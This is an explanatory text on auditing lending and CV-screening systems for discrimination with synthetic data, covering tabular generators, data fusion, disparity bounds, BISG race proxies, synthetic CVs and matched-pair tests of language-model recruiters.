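A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. One turns random numbers into records, and the other learns to distinguish those records from real ones. The two train against each other until the invented records are hard to spot.

CTGAN adapts this method to tables with two main changes, described in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026). It rescales numerical columns around their separate peaks, which helps if, for example, incomes cluster around part-time and full-time pay. It also trains the first network to produce records with a requested value, such as a particular occupation, so that the network gets enough practice with rare values. But CTGAN's records won't necessarily match any specific table of counts, and it has no diagram that an auditor could check for missing links.

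To train a *diffusion model*, the designer adds increasing amounts of noise to real records, and a network learns to remove it. To generate an applicant, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) argues that this suits tables because the noise affects each feature separately, so the network has to learn to restore each one from the others. The features also need no particular order, unlike the words in a sentence.

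*Language models* have to generate a record's features in some order. GReaT, an early example, writes each record as a sentence, such as "income is 32,000, savings are 4,000, repaid is yes", and trains a language model on those sentences. The model then writes new sentences one piece at a time, so in this example it generates income before savings. A program converts the sentences back into rows. In principle any order can describe any joint distribution, since each feature can depend on all the earlier ones, but the links between features may be harder to learn this way. GReaT shuffles the order during training to reduce the problem.

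### How the generators compare

The best generator depends on what it has to preserve. Jiang and colleagues tested 13 generators, without privacy noise, on 23 real-world datasets and six with known causal structures. The table gives some of their scores on the real-world data. The first column shows how well models trained on the synthetic records predicted one outcome, and the second shows how well such models predicted each variable from the others. The scores are rescaled between the worst and best results on each dataset, so they show relative standing, not absolute accuracy.

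| Generator | One outcome | Every column |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian network | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| CTGAN | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| TabDiff (diffusion) | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GReaT (language model) | 0.23 | 0.20 |

SMOTE, which had the best result in the first column, creates each new record at a random point between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours, without using a neural network. Cormode and colleagues warn that if several people in the file are similar, this produces near-duplicates of them, so SMOTE may offer no useful privacy protection.

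The second column matters more for an audit, because the auditor often doesn't know which features the system uses and so needs realistic links among all of them. The three diffusion models did clearly better than the others on this measure. The Bayesian network did badly partly because algorithms for finding the right arrows often struggle with more than ten features, as Jiang and colleagues note.

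Shrivastava looked at only one outcome per dataset and reached a less favourable view of neural generators. The study compared CTGAN, TabDDPM and a third neural generator, TVAE, with four simple methods on eight datasets, using between 200 and 20,000 source records. In 23 of the 24 combinations of neural generator and dataset, the neural generator did not beat the best simple method by more than chance variation with any number of source records. The best simple method was usually a form of SMOTE. With 200 records from a credit-default dataset, the better form of SMOTE scored 0.711, about the same as real records, while TabDDPM scored 0.606 and CTGAN 0.550.

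Which method scores higher sometimes depends on the number of source records. With 200 records from the census data, CTGAN scored 0.54 and a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces correlations between pairs of columns, scored 0.67. With 10,000 records, CTGAN scored 0.88 and the copula 0.79. In 81% of the combinations of dataset and size, however, the gap between the two best methods was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. An auditor should therefore generate several sets and not rely on a small lead in a published ranking.

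Adding differential privacy changes the accuracy ranking. Chen and colleagues found that AIM and PrivMRF, a similar method based on count tables, were the most accurate, though slow. They left out GANs because earlier private versions performed poorly. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), classifiers trained on records from two private GANs scored as low as 0.51 on census data, barely better than guessing. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026), AIM and PrivMRF were again among the most accurate at ε = 1. This is likely because one person changes a count by only one, whereas a neural network has many parameters to protect, and larger networks need more noise.

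Chen and colleagues also excluded language models because these are trained on large amounts of public data, which could include the datasets used in the test. That overlap would inflate the models' scores.

Generators built from decision trees are a newer alternative. *Trees to Flows and Back* (2026) introduces a tree-guided generator that, in the paper's own tests, gave the most accurate predictions on three of five datasets and ran twice as fast as TabDDPM. *XGenBoost* (2026) cautions that several earlier tree-based generators scale poorly to large tables. For now, TabSyn or TabDiff is a reasonable first choice for a large file that needs no formal privacy guarantee, and AIM for one that does.

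### Asking for more records of one group

An auditor who wants to study a small group can use *conditional sampling* to generate more records from that group. In the three-feature network, she fixes the group as B and draws only income and history. If the generator doesn't allow this, she can produce a large batch and keep the records she wants, though if the group makes up 2% of applicants, she will throw away 49 records out of 50. The extra records reduce chance variation from sampling but don't correct the generator's own errors.

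The test set no longer matches the applicant population, so the auditor has to give each record a weight:

weight = group's share of the applicant population / group's share of the test set

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to a lender, and 80 of the women and 20 of the men are disabled. The lender approves 30% of disabled applicants and 60% of the others, regardless of sex. It therefore approves 276 women (55.2%) and 294 men (58.8%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.94.

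To study disability more closely, the auditor generates 900 disabled applicants and 900 others. The disabled applicants now include 720 women and 180 men, and the others are still 420 women and 480 men. She can compare disabled applicants with the rest without weights. But if she uses the same records to compare women with men, she finds that the lender approves 468 of 1,140 women (41.1%) and 342 of 660 men (51.8%). The ratio falls to 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold, only because she added so many disabled women.

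The weights correct this. Disabled applicants are 10% of the population and 50% of the test set, so each gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The others each get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With these weights, the ratio returns to 0.94. Any errors in the population shares carry over to the weights, and if the shares come from noisy counts, the weights for the smallest groups will be the least reliable.

A more thorough approach is to train a separate generator for each group. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) use 1% of the privacy budget ε to estimate group sizes with added noise and the rest to train the generators. Each person belongs to only one group, so every generator can use the full remaining budget. The researchers then combine the generators in proportion to the noisy group sizes.

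This method cannot lose the link between group and history the way the hand-worked network did, since each group has its own probabilities. But each generator learns from fewer people. Even if income and savings are related in the same way in every group, each generator has to learn this from its own group alone, whereas a shared generator could use the whole file.

### Ruling out impossible applicants

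Generators sometimes produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. Cormode and colleagues point out that even swapping values between real people, an early way of disguising census records, can create impossible combinations. Adding noise to counts can do the same by turning a zero into a positive number.

The safest rules exclude values that have no meaning. In the NIST contest, the organisers' file allowed education codes from 0 to 99, but the census documentation listed only 13. McKenna and colleagues restricted the generator to those 13 so that it could not produce records with meaningless codes.

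Some of their other rules removed real possibilities. They capped wages at 5,000 because more than 99.95% of the practice records had either a lower wage or a missing-value code. They also kept only values that appeared in both the organisers' file and the documentation, which excluded some possible values that only the documentation listed. These choices made sense in a contest judged on overall accuracy, but in an audit, the few people affected might be the ones the system treats unusually.

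Rules about what is normal are even riskier. A rule that work experience cannot exceed age minus 18 removes applicants who left school at 16 to work. A rule that everyone must have three years of addresses removes recent refugees and people who have been homeless. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 10 lack a full address history, and in group B, 80 do. If the lender refuses everyone with an incomplete history and approves half of the rest, the selection rates are 49.5% for group A and 46% for group B. If the auditor first discards the incomplete histories as errors, both rates become 50%.

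Rules meant to protect privacy can delete realistic applicants. *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), by an expert group set up by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, suggests checking whether a generated record accidentally matches a real one and discarding it if necessary. This could work for detailed records, where exact matches are rare. But in the three-feature example, all eight possible combinations occur in the real file, so discarding every match would leave no applicants.

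Whoever holds the real records can test a rule by first applying it to those records. If some of them break the rule, the holder should find out whether they contain mistakes or just describe unusual lives. The auditor should also count how many generated applicants each rule removes from each group, and run the audit with and without any rule that removes many more from one group than from another.

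## Adding protected attributes from a second dataset

A generator can't learn how race relates to savings from records that leave out race. Many lenders' files have savings, occupation and repayments but no race, while a census has occupation and race but nothing about loans. Some people will be in both, but the auditor can't match them without a common identifier. She can still combine the two files statistically, a technique known as *data fusion*.

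### Joining two files through occupation

Occupation is in both files, so it can serve as the link. Call the loan outcome x₁, savings x₂, occupation x₃ and race x₄. The lender's file gives the joint distribution of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the census gives that of x₃ and x₄. The standard way to combine them is

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = p(x₃) × p(x₁, x₂ | x₃) × p(x₄ | x₃)

where the vertical bar means "given". To invent an applicant, the auditor first draws an occupation, such as nursing. She then draws an outcome and savings from the nurses in the lender's file, and a race from the nurses in the census.

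Because she draws race separately from savings, Black and white nurses in her test set are equally likely to have high savings and equally likely to repay. The formula is right only if that is also true of real nurses, and of people in every other occupation. The *conditional-independence assumption* is that, among people in the same occupation, race is unrelated to savings or repayment. She can't confirm this from either file, because neither contains both race and savings. *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) credits Sims with first pointing out, in 1972, that methods for merging files usually rely on this assumption without stating it.

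This assumption is awkward for an audit because the auditor wants to know whether groups differ, and the formula removes every difference between them except those due to their different occupations.

### A test on three public datasets

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested fusion on datasets that do record protected attributes, so they could compare the fused records with real ones. Adult has 45,222 US census records and is used to predict income. COMPAS covers 5,278 people whom an American risk-assessment tool scored for likelihood of reoffending. German Credit covers 1,000 borrowers.

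They set aside 30% of each dataset as real test data and split the rest by column into two files that shared one variable. One file stood in for a census and held the protected attributes, while the other held the remaining features and the outcome label. They made two such splits of each dataset. The shared variable was family relationship or marital status in Adult, a general or a violence risk score in COMPAS, and property or housing in German Credit.

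They then joined each pair of files in three ways. *Independence given overlap* uses the formula above, and averages the two files' figures if they differ on how common each value of the shared variable is. *Marginal preservation* keeps one file's distribution unchanged, such as the lender's, and adds race according to occupation. *Latent naive Bayes* assumes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden classes and that all features are unrelated within a class. An algorithm estimates each person's class, recalculates the distribution of features in each class, and repeats until the results stabilize.

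The eighteen synthetic sets, made from six splits with three methods, looked much like the real test records. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the averages for the three datasets ranged from 0.966 to 0.991 for single features and from 0.926 to 0.978 for pairs of features. A classifier trained to tell synthetic records from real ones was right only 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

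To compare fairness results, Ramineni and colleagues trained a decision tree on the file without protected attributes and ran it on both the synthetic and the real test records. The table shows how far the synthetic results were from the real ones. "Ratio" is the disadvantaged group's impact ratio, and the "no links" columns are for a baseline set in which every feature is drawn separately.

| Dataset and attribute | Ratio, fused sets | Ratio, no links | Equal opportunity, fused sets | Equal opportunity, no links |
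|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.063–0.144 | 0.390 | 0.005–0.022 | 0.023 |
| Adult, sex | 0.002–0.162 | 0.669 | 0.030–0.148 | 0.071 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.057 | 0.211 | 0.016–0.063 | 0.146 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016–0.079 | 0.138 | 0.010–0.054 | 0.012 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170–0.218 | 0.195 | 0.048–0.085 | 0.062 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015–0.068 | 0.024 | 0.045–0.071 | 0.056 |

A set with no links gives both groups about the same selection rate, so its error is roughly the size of the real disparity. This suggests that the real ratio for sex in Adult was about a third. Four of the six fused sets came within 0.05 of it, which is impressive for two files with only one variable in common. The fused sets also did well on race in COMPAS, where CTGAN was off by 0.212 despite being trained on complete records.

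Other results are less reassuring. For race in Adult, the error was often above 0.11, enough to turn a failing ratio of 0.75 into a passing 0.86. On equal opportunity by sex in Adult, half the fused sets did no better than the set with no links. German Credit had almost no disparity by sex. It did have one by age, and the fused sets seem to have missed nearly all of it. Ramineni and colleagues write that the fused sets still outperformed the baselines on age, but the error of the set with no links falls in the middle of the fused sets' range.

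### Why real files would be harder to join

Both files in each test came from the same people, so the shared variable had the same distribution in both. Its distribution would differ between a real census and a real lender's file. If office workers are 60% of the lender's applicants and 40% of the census, averaging gives 50%, which describes neither population. An auditor who wants to represent applicants should keep the lender's shares. Even then, the census gives the racial mix of all office workers, which may differ from the mix of those who apply for loans. Ramineni and colleagues acknowledge that they only simulated separate files, and suggest trying real public data next.

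The shared variables were also unusually informative. Adult's original relationship column distinguishes husbands from wives, which would have revealed the sex of most married people. Ramineni and colleagues merged the two into "spouse", but husbands far outnumber wives in Adult, so a spouse is still probably a man. In COMPAS, the shared variable was a risk score, which no census would contain.

The age result in German Credit may be closer to what an auditor should expect. The lender's file recorded how long each borrower had been in their job, and few people under 25 can have been in a job for seven years. Fusion preserves this link between age and job tenure only to the extent that housing or property explains it.

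### How fusion can erase a disparity

Suppose 100 people share one occupation, half from group A and half from group B. The lender approves anyone with high savings.

| | High savings (approved) | Low savings (refused) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Group B | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.43. But the lender's file contains only the bottom row of the table, and the census contains only the last column. Fusion assigns savings without regard to group, so it puts 25 people in each cell. The auditor then finds a selection rate of 50% for both groups and an impact ratio of 1.00.

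She can't fix this with more records, because the two files are compatible with any selection rate for B, from 0% (if all 50 people with high savings belong to A) to 100% (if they all belong to B).

The Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality gives the general rule for these limits. If a share g of people belong to group B and the lender approves a share s of everyone, the share who are both in B and approved is at least the larger of 0 and g + s − 1, and at most the smaller of g and s. Dividing by g gives the possible selection rates for B. With g and s both 0.5, they run from 0% to 100%. If the lender approved 95% of people and B made up 10%, they would run from 50% to 100%, a narrower range but still not a very useful one.

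Fusion can also exaggerate a disparity. If members of B mostly work in occupations with low savings but save more than their colleagues from A, fusion will keep the difference between occupations but lose the offsetting difference within them.

### Reporting a range

Reporting the full range of disparities consistent with the two files is more honest than reporting a single estimate. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that separate files, however large, generally can't determine the disparity unless the variables they share perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes. They call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious" and give formulas for the smallest range certain to include the true figure, assuming that both files describe the same population.

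A range can still settle the question. Suppose both files also record which of two neighbourhoods each of the 100 people lives in.

| Neighbourhood | People | Group B (census) | Approved (lender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| South | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The lender could have approved anywhere from none to all 10 members of B in North. It approved 10 people in South, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to B. So it approved at most 20 of the 50 members of B, or 40%. The other approvals must have gone to A, so A's approval rate is at least 60%. The impact ratio is therefore at most 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so the auditor can report a result below four-fifths without assuming anything about how race and savings are related.

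With real data, the ranges are often less decisive. Kallus and colleagues tried the method on about 15,000 US mortgage applications whose applicants had reported their race. They hid race and used county, income or both as the shared variables. All the ranges contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. Using income as well as county barely helped, because income added little information about race. The ranges were much narrower in their other example, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because some of the shared variables, unlike anything in a lender's file, were genetic and closely related to both race and dose.

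An auditor can narrow the range by adding a milder assumption than conditional independence. Kallus and colleagues assumed that the racial mix of approved applicants, and of refused applicants, changes only gradually as income rises. With income as the only shared variable, they could then show that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate, but not how large any difference was.

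In a second paper, *Beyond Internal Data: Bounding and Estimating Fairness from Incomplete Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) also calculate a range of possible values. They simulated 25,000 pairs of files with three yes-or-no variables each. The range always contained the true difference in selection rates, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. They suggest using the average of all the possible values as an estimate. Its errors averaged almost zero across the simulation, but their standard deviation was 15 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be badly wrong in a single audit.

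Their example with the Adult dataset was more useful. Using only capital gains, marital status and sex, they found that every possible ratio was below 0.8. They got their ranges by trying 100 values for each unknown. With five variables, that method would require trying 10³⁶ combinations. The formulas from Kallus and colleagues avoid that search when there are two groups.

### Adding a small linked sample

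More shared variables make conditional independence more plausible, but even several may not be enough. In *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information*, Fosdick, De Yoreo and Reiter (2015) split 3,567 people from a publisher's survey into two files. One recorded who owned an e-book reader, and the other recorded how many hours people read each week. Both included sex, age, work status and income. In the original survey, 3.7% of people owned an e-book reader and read for less than an hour a week. In the fused data, the figure was 7.7%.

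Fosdick and colleagues then added what they call "glue", a set of people whose e-reader ownership and reading hours were both known, along with their sex and age. With 1,784 such people, the estimate fell to 4.2%. This is strong evidence that linked records help, although the sample was half the size of the survey and came from the same respondents.

A lender could get a linked sample by asking some applicants to state their race. In the example with 100 people in one occupation, suppose the auditor surveyed another 50 from each group and found the true rates of 70% and 30%. The 95% margin of error on the 40-point gap would be about 18 points, so she could be confident that the gap existed, but she would not know its exact size. She could not establish that the gap existed from unlinked data, however much she had.

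But some applicants will decline to answer, and Fosdick and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample can cancel out the benefit. As a check, they suggest using the linked sample to predict something that one of the large files already records. In one simulation they distorted reading hours in the linked sample, and the resulting predictions put 57% of people in the lowest band when the true share was 41%. An auditor could use her linked sample to predict savings and compare the results with the lender's file. A mismatch would be a clear warning, but a match would not prove that the relationship between race and savings was right.

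### Guessing race from surname and address

American lenders and regulators often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This is also a form of data fusion, with surname and address as the shared variables. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, where r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

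The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose there are only two groups, and that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. Her area is home to 2 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 6 of every 100,000 white people. The products are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the probability that she is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 2.4), or one in three.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. But BISG needs names and addresses, so an outside auditor without the lender's files can't use it, and it doesn't estimate disability.

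The formula relies on surname and address being unrelated within each racial group. Greengard and Gelman, in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), explain why they often aren't. For example, relatives with the same surname may live near each other. The census also counts both Indian and Chinese Americans as Asian, although they have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

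The census data behind BISG have gaps too. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG's overall error rate on Florida voter records was 15.1%, but it missed 99% of people in the "Other" category. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) mentions that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people, possibly because the census data it uses date from 2010.

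Even fairly accurate guesses about group membership can distort the measured disparity. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B are selected, and a fifth of the people labelled B really belong to A. If the mislabelled people are selected at the same rate as the rest of A, the rate for those labelled B will be 38%. Xin and colleagues show that this mixing pulls estimates towards the majority group's figure even when most labels are right. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that errors in predicting race reduced the measured gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%.

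But Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage applicants in which BISG tended to overstate the disparities found using applicants' self-reported race. This could happen because BISG assigns Black people the highest probability of being Black when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are poorer, the people it labels Black will have lower approval rates than Black applicants in general.

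An auditor can avoid assigning each applicant a single race by using the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant above counts as one-third Black and two-thirds white. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, point out that this is reliable only under the same conditional-independence assumption, that race and approval are unrelated once you know the surname and address. They consider this assumption unsound for most lending.

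They propose fitting a regression of approvals on the race probabilities, which relies on the opposite assumption, that surname and address tell you nothing more about approval once you know an applicant's race. McCartan and colleagues took a similar approach earlier, in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), but assumed this only of surnames. The assumption can fail for surnames too. Their paper notes that an Asian American called Gupta is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans in general.

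The estimated selection rates can depend heavily on the auditor's choice of assumption. In the example with North and South, weighting gives rates of 68% for A and 32% for B, close to the true 70% and 30%, while regression gives 100% and 0%. Both results fit the lender's file and the census perfectly, so the auditor can't use those files to choose between them.

In a test on mortgage data from Los Angeles, Fisher and colleagues' method reduced the error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they also replaced the standard race probabilities with ones that took income into account. The test was also partly simulated, because public mortgage data contain no surnames. If the researchers assigned invented surnames according to race alone, the surnames would have met the regression's assumption automatically.

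## Synthetic CVs and matched pairs

To test a CV screener, an auditor needs whole documents, which are harder to generate than rows in a lender's file. Unlike a row, which has a fixed set of columns, a CV can list any number of jobs, and its parts have to make sense together: a master's degree comes after a bachelor's, the jobs fit into the available years, and the skills are ones the person could have learned along the way. A generator could get the frequency of every degree, employer and job title right and still combine them implausibly, for example by giving a newly qualified nurse 20 years' experience running a law firm.

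Protected attributes are also harder to isolate in a CV than in a table. The auditor can delete a table's column for sex, but a CV might mention a women's football team or a year of parental leave, and a graduation date of 1984 reveals the applicant's approximate age. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, an audit of a CV sorter used for academic vacancies, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) warn that such clues survive when software removes names and contact details.

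One option is to turn each CV into a table row. In *Improving Fairness Assessments with Synthetic Data*, van Els, Graus and Beauxis-Aussalet did this for a recruitment company's system that recommends candidates. They fitted a Gaussian copula to the records of 43,595 candidates and generated 521,074 synthetic ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the synthetic records scored 0.76 for matching the distributions of numerical features, but only 0.29 for categorical features, such as degrees and job titles. They also scored zero on a test of how well they hid candidates' gender and nationality. The researchers concluded that their methods were not ready for practical use.

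Another option is to base synthetic CVs on the outlines of real careers. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) started with about 3,000 job histories modelled on anonymised CVs in *Bias in the Tails*. They described each job using four tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and produced 1,073 CVs covering 232 job titles. The order and length of the jobs are realistic, but the descriptions of the work all use O*NET's standard wording.

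### From donated CVs to synthetic ones

In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) built whole CVs from real, donated ones. Between June 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,139 usable donations, containing 1,211 CVs, from workers and jobseekers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Donors also gave their age, gender, religion and origin, and said whether they had a disability.

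The researchers removed names, addresses, photographs and contact details by hand, had the CVs machine-translated into English, and used a commercial program to sort the text into education, jobs and skills. They used 948 of the CVs. The rest were duplicates, incomplete, too long or in the wrong format.

They then split the information into three tables, with the rows in random order, so that no table shows where a particular Muslim or disabled donor worked. The first holds each CV and its donor's personal characteristics, without the names of employers and universities. The second holds each donor's employers, universities and skills, without personal characteristics. The third lists the employers and universities of everyone in a sector who shares a characteristic, such as women in IT, but only if at least five CVs qualify.

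To generate a CV, the program needs a sector, a number of years of experience and at least one personal characteristic. Suppose the request is for a woman in sales with up to four years of experience. The program looks for donated CVs that fit and stops if it finds fewer than 20. Otherwise, it builds the new CV in five steps:

1. It decides how many degrees, jobs and skills to include, using the numbers found in donated CVs with each of the requested characteristics.
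2. It takes the donated CVs that fit, fills in the missing employers and universities from the lists for similar people, and checks that the combination doesn't match or nearly match a real donor's.
3. From these CVs, it picks a first degree at random and may add later degrees in a similar subject.
4. It picks a job and adds later, similar jobs until it runs out of suitable ones or has filled the years of experience.
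5. It adds the skills most often associated with those degrees and jobs.

The program produced 2,218 CVs, and the researchers kept 1,730 after a manual check.

### Who is in the set

Compared with European workers as a whole, LGBTQ+ people, ethnic minorities and disabled people were over-represented among the donors, as were people in IT, engineering, business and clerical jobs. Spanish-language donations made up 78% of the total. Saldivar and colleagues consider the donors representative in gender, age and whether they feel foreign where they live, but an auditor would still need to know how the donors compare with the people who apply to a particular employer.

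The 20-CV minimum protects donors who belong to small groups, but it leaves those groups out of the audit and makes the synthetic CVs less varied than the donations. Although 84 donors had a disability, none of the synthetic CVs represents a disabled person, and the only religion represented is Christianity. No CV combines two characteristics, so an auditor can't use the set to study older women, for example. Over half of the CVs are for clerical or business jobs, and none are for construction or transport. Only 20 of the 1,730 CVs have 10 to 14 years of experience, while 714 have 15 or more.

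The researchers compared the synthetic CVs with the donations one variable at a time, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The scores ranged from 0.01 for gender to 0.25 for LGBTQ+ status. The score of 0.04 for minority status is puzzling because it indicates a nearly perfect match, yet half of the CVs generated with that characteristic represent members of a minority, compared with a fifth of the donors.

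These comparisons also cover only one attribute at a time, so a set with equal numbers of men and women would score well on gender even if it gave both the same careers. For an audit, it matters more whether men's and women's CVs differ as they do among real applicants, for example in the length of gaps between jobs. The program doesn't model those gaps, and their length depends on the jobs it picks.

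The researchers also asked 300 online workers to judge whether CVs were real or artificial. Each worker saw five real and five artificial CVs in the same plain format. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The artificial CVs were therefore believable individually, but a set of believable CVs can still contain far too many of one kind of person.

### Careers that the check removed

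In the manual check, a research assistant rated each CV for coherence from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded the 488 CVs (22%) that scored below 4. Some were probably nonsense, such as a salesperson with a high-school diploma who was an expert in schizophrenia therapies. But the rules also excluded a web design graduate working as a motorcycle mechanic, a chief executive who later became an accounting assistant, and someone with a master's degree in microprocessors and a doctorate in law. Saldivar and colleagues acknowledge that careers as divergent as the last two are possible.

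This check can hide a disparity, just as a rule against incomplete address histories can. Refugees whose qualifications aren't recognised often take jobs unrelated to their degrees, and some parents return to work in more junior positions, so a screener that rejects unusual careers could disadvantage both groups. The article doesn't report how many CVs the check removed from each group.

### What a matched pair measures

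An auditor who only wants to know whether a screener reacts to a protected attribute can use matched pairs, which don't need a realistic population. The method comes from *correspondence studies*, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. After Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with names, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in reply rates between white and Black names at about 3.2 percentage points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study and 1.6 in the later one, after adjusting for employer and occupation. Sending fictitious CVs to employers raises legal questions that don't arise when an auditor tests a language model directly.

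Only pairs with different outcomes affect the estimate:

gap = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant succeeds, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant succeeds, and n is the number of pairs. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024. The gap, (b − c)/n, was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, so the names must have caused the gap, apart from any chance variation.

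This average is not the disparity that real applicants face, partly because the researchers choose how many pairs to send to each job. Suppose a screener approves 30% of white-named applicants and 20% of Black-named ones for sales jobs, but 30% of both for accounting jobs. An experiment with equal numbers of pairs for each job finds a gap of 5 points. Among real Black applicants, the screener's reaction to their names lowers the overall approval rate by 1 point if a tenth of them apply for sales jobs, and by 9 points if nine-tenths do. The real disparity would also reflect any difference in the groups' qualifications, which matched pairs exclude by design.

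### What else changes with the name

Besides race, a name can suggest age, religion, social class or whether someone's parents were immigrants, and a screener could be reacting to any of these. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat their racial labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about a person. Using many names for each group helps average out the quirks of individual names, but it can't remove an association that most of the group's names share.

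Stating the attribute openly creates other problems. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) signalled an applicant's demographic group sometimes with a name and sometimes with an award from a professional association for that group. Associations for Black or female professionals are common, but the same kind of award for white men might suggest the applicant's politics as well as his race.

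Changing one attribute and keeping everything else the same may also produce an applicant who couldn't exist. Age is the hardest attribute to change this way. A CV with a degree from 2019 and five years of work probably belongs to someone under 30. To make the applicant 60, the auditor has to add about 30 years of work, which changes the qualifications, or leave those years unexplained, which gives an employer another reason to reject the applicant.

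*Counterfactual fairness*, a related idea from philosophy and computer science, requires that a decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that this definition corresponds almost directly to matched pairs. But counterfactual fairness holds fixed only the features that the protected attribute doesn't influence. If being a woman made someone more likely to take parental leave, the male version of her might not have taken it. A matched pair keeps the leave in both CVs, so it tests only whether the screener would treat the same document differently under another name, which is still a useful test for disparate treatment.

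Matched pairs also miss differences in how groups write, because everything else stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that their results are probably a lower bound on real bias, because real CVs contain more wording and stylistic cues linked to demographic groups. This is plausible, though some of those cues could also help a disadvantaged group.

### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models on 6,007 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US, dropping one advertisement because of missing data. For each job, they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The researchers tested 13 of the models for gender bias in the same way. The table shows some of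 the results in percentage points, where a positive number means the model favoured white or male applicants.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white or male applicants. The newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black and female applicants, by up to 3.01 points for race (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.80 points for gender (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias after initial training caused the reversal. That may be right, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the comparison between generations depends on a single older model.

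A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving the gap of 3 points. An applicant who lost an interview because of their name would still be harmed, even if another applicant gained one because of theirs.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

A screener can treat applicants equally and still fail to recognise a good one. Castleman and colleagues therefore created pairs in which one candidate was better qualified by design. They took 186 real job descriptions and had a language model write a CV for each with exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of these to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three of the employer's preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. Nine models compared the CVs and could decline to choose.

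When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one 87% of the time if Claude had written the CVs and 93% if Gemini had. When they differed by three, it chose the better one 99% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B chose the better candidate only 44% and 50% of the time, respectively, with one difference, and 76% and 88% with three. Most models' mistakes were failures to choose, and they seldom picked the worse candidate.

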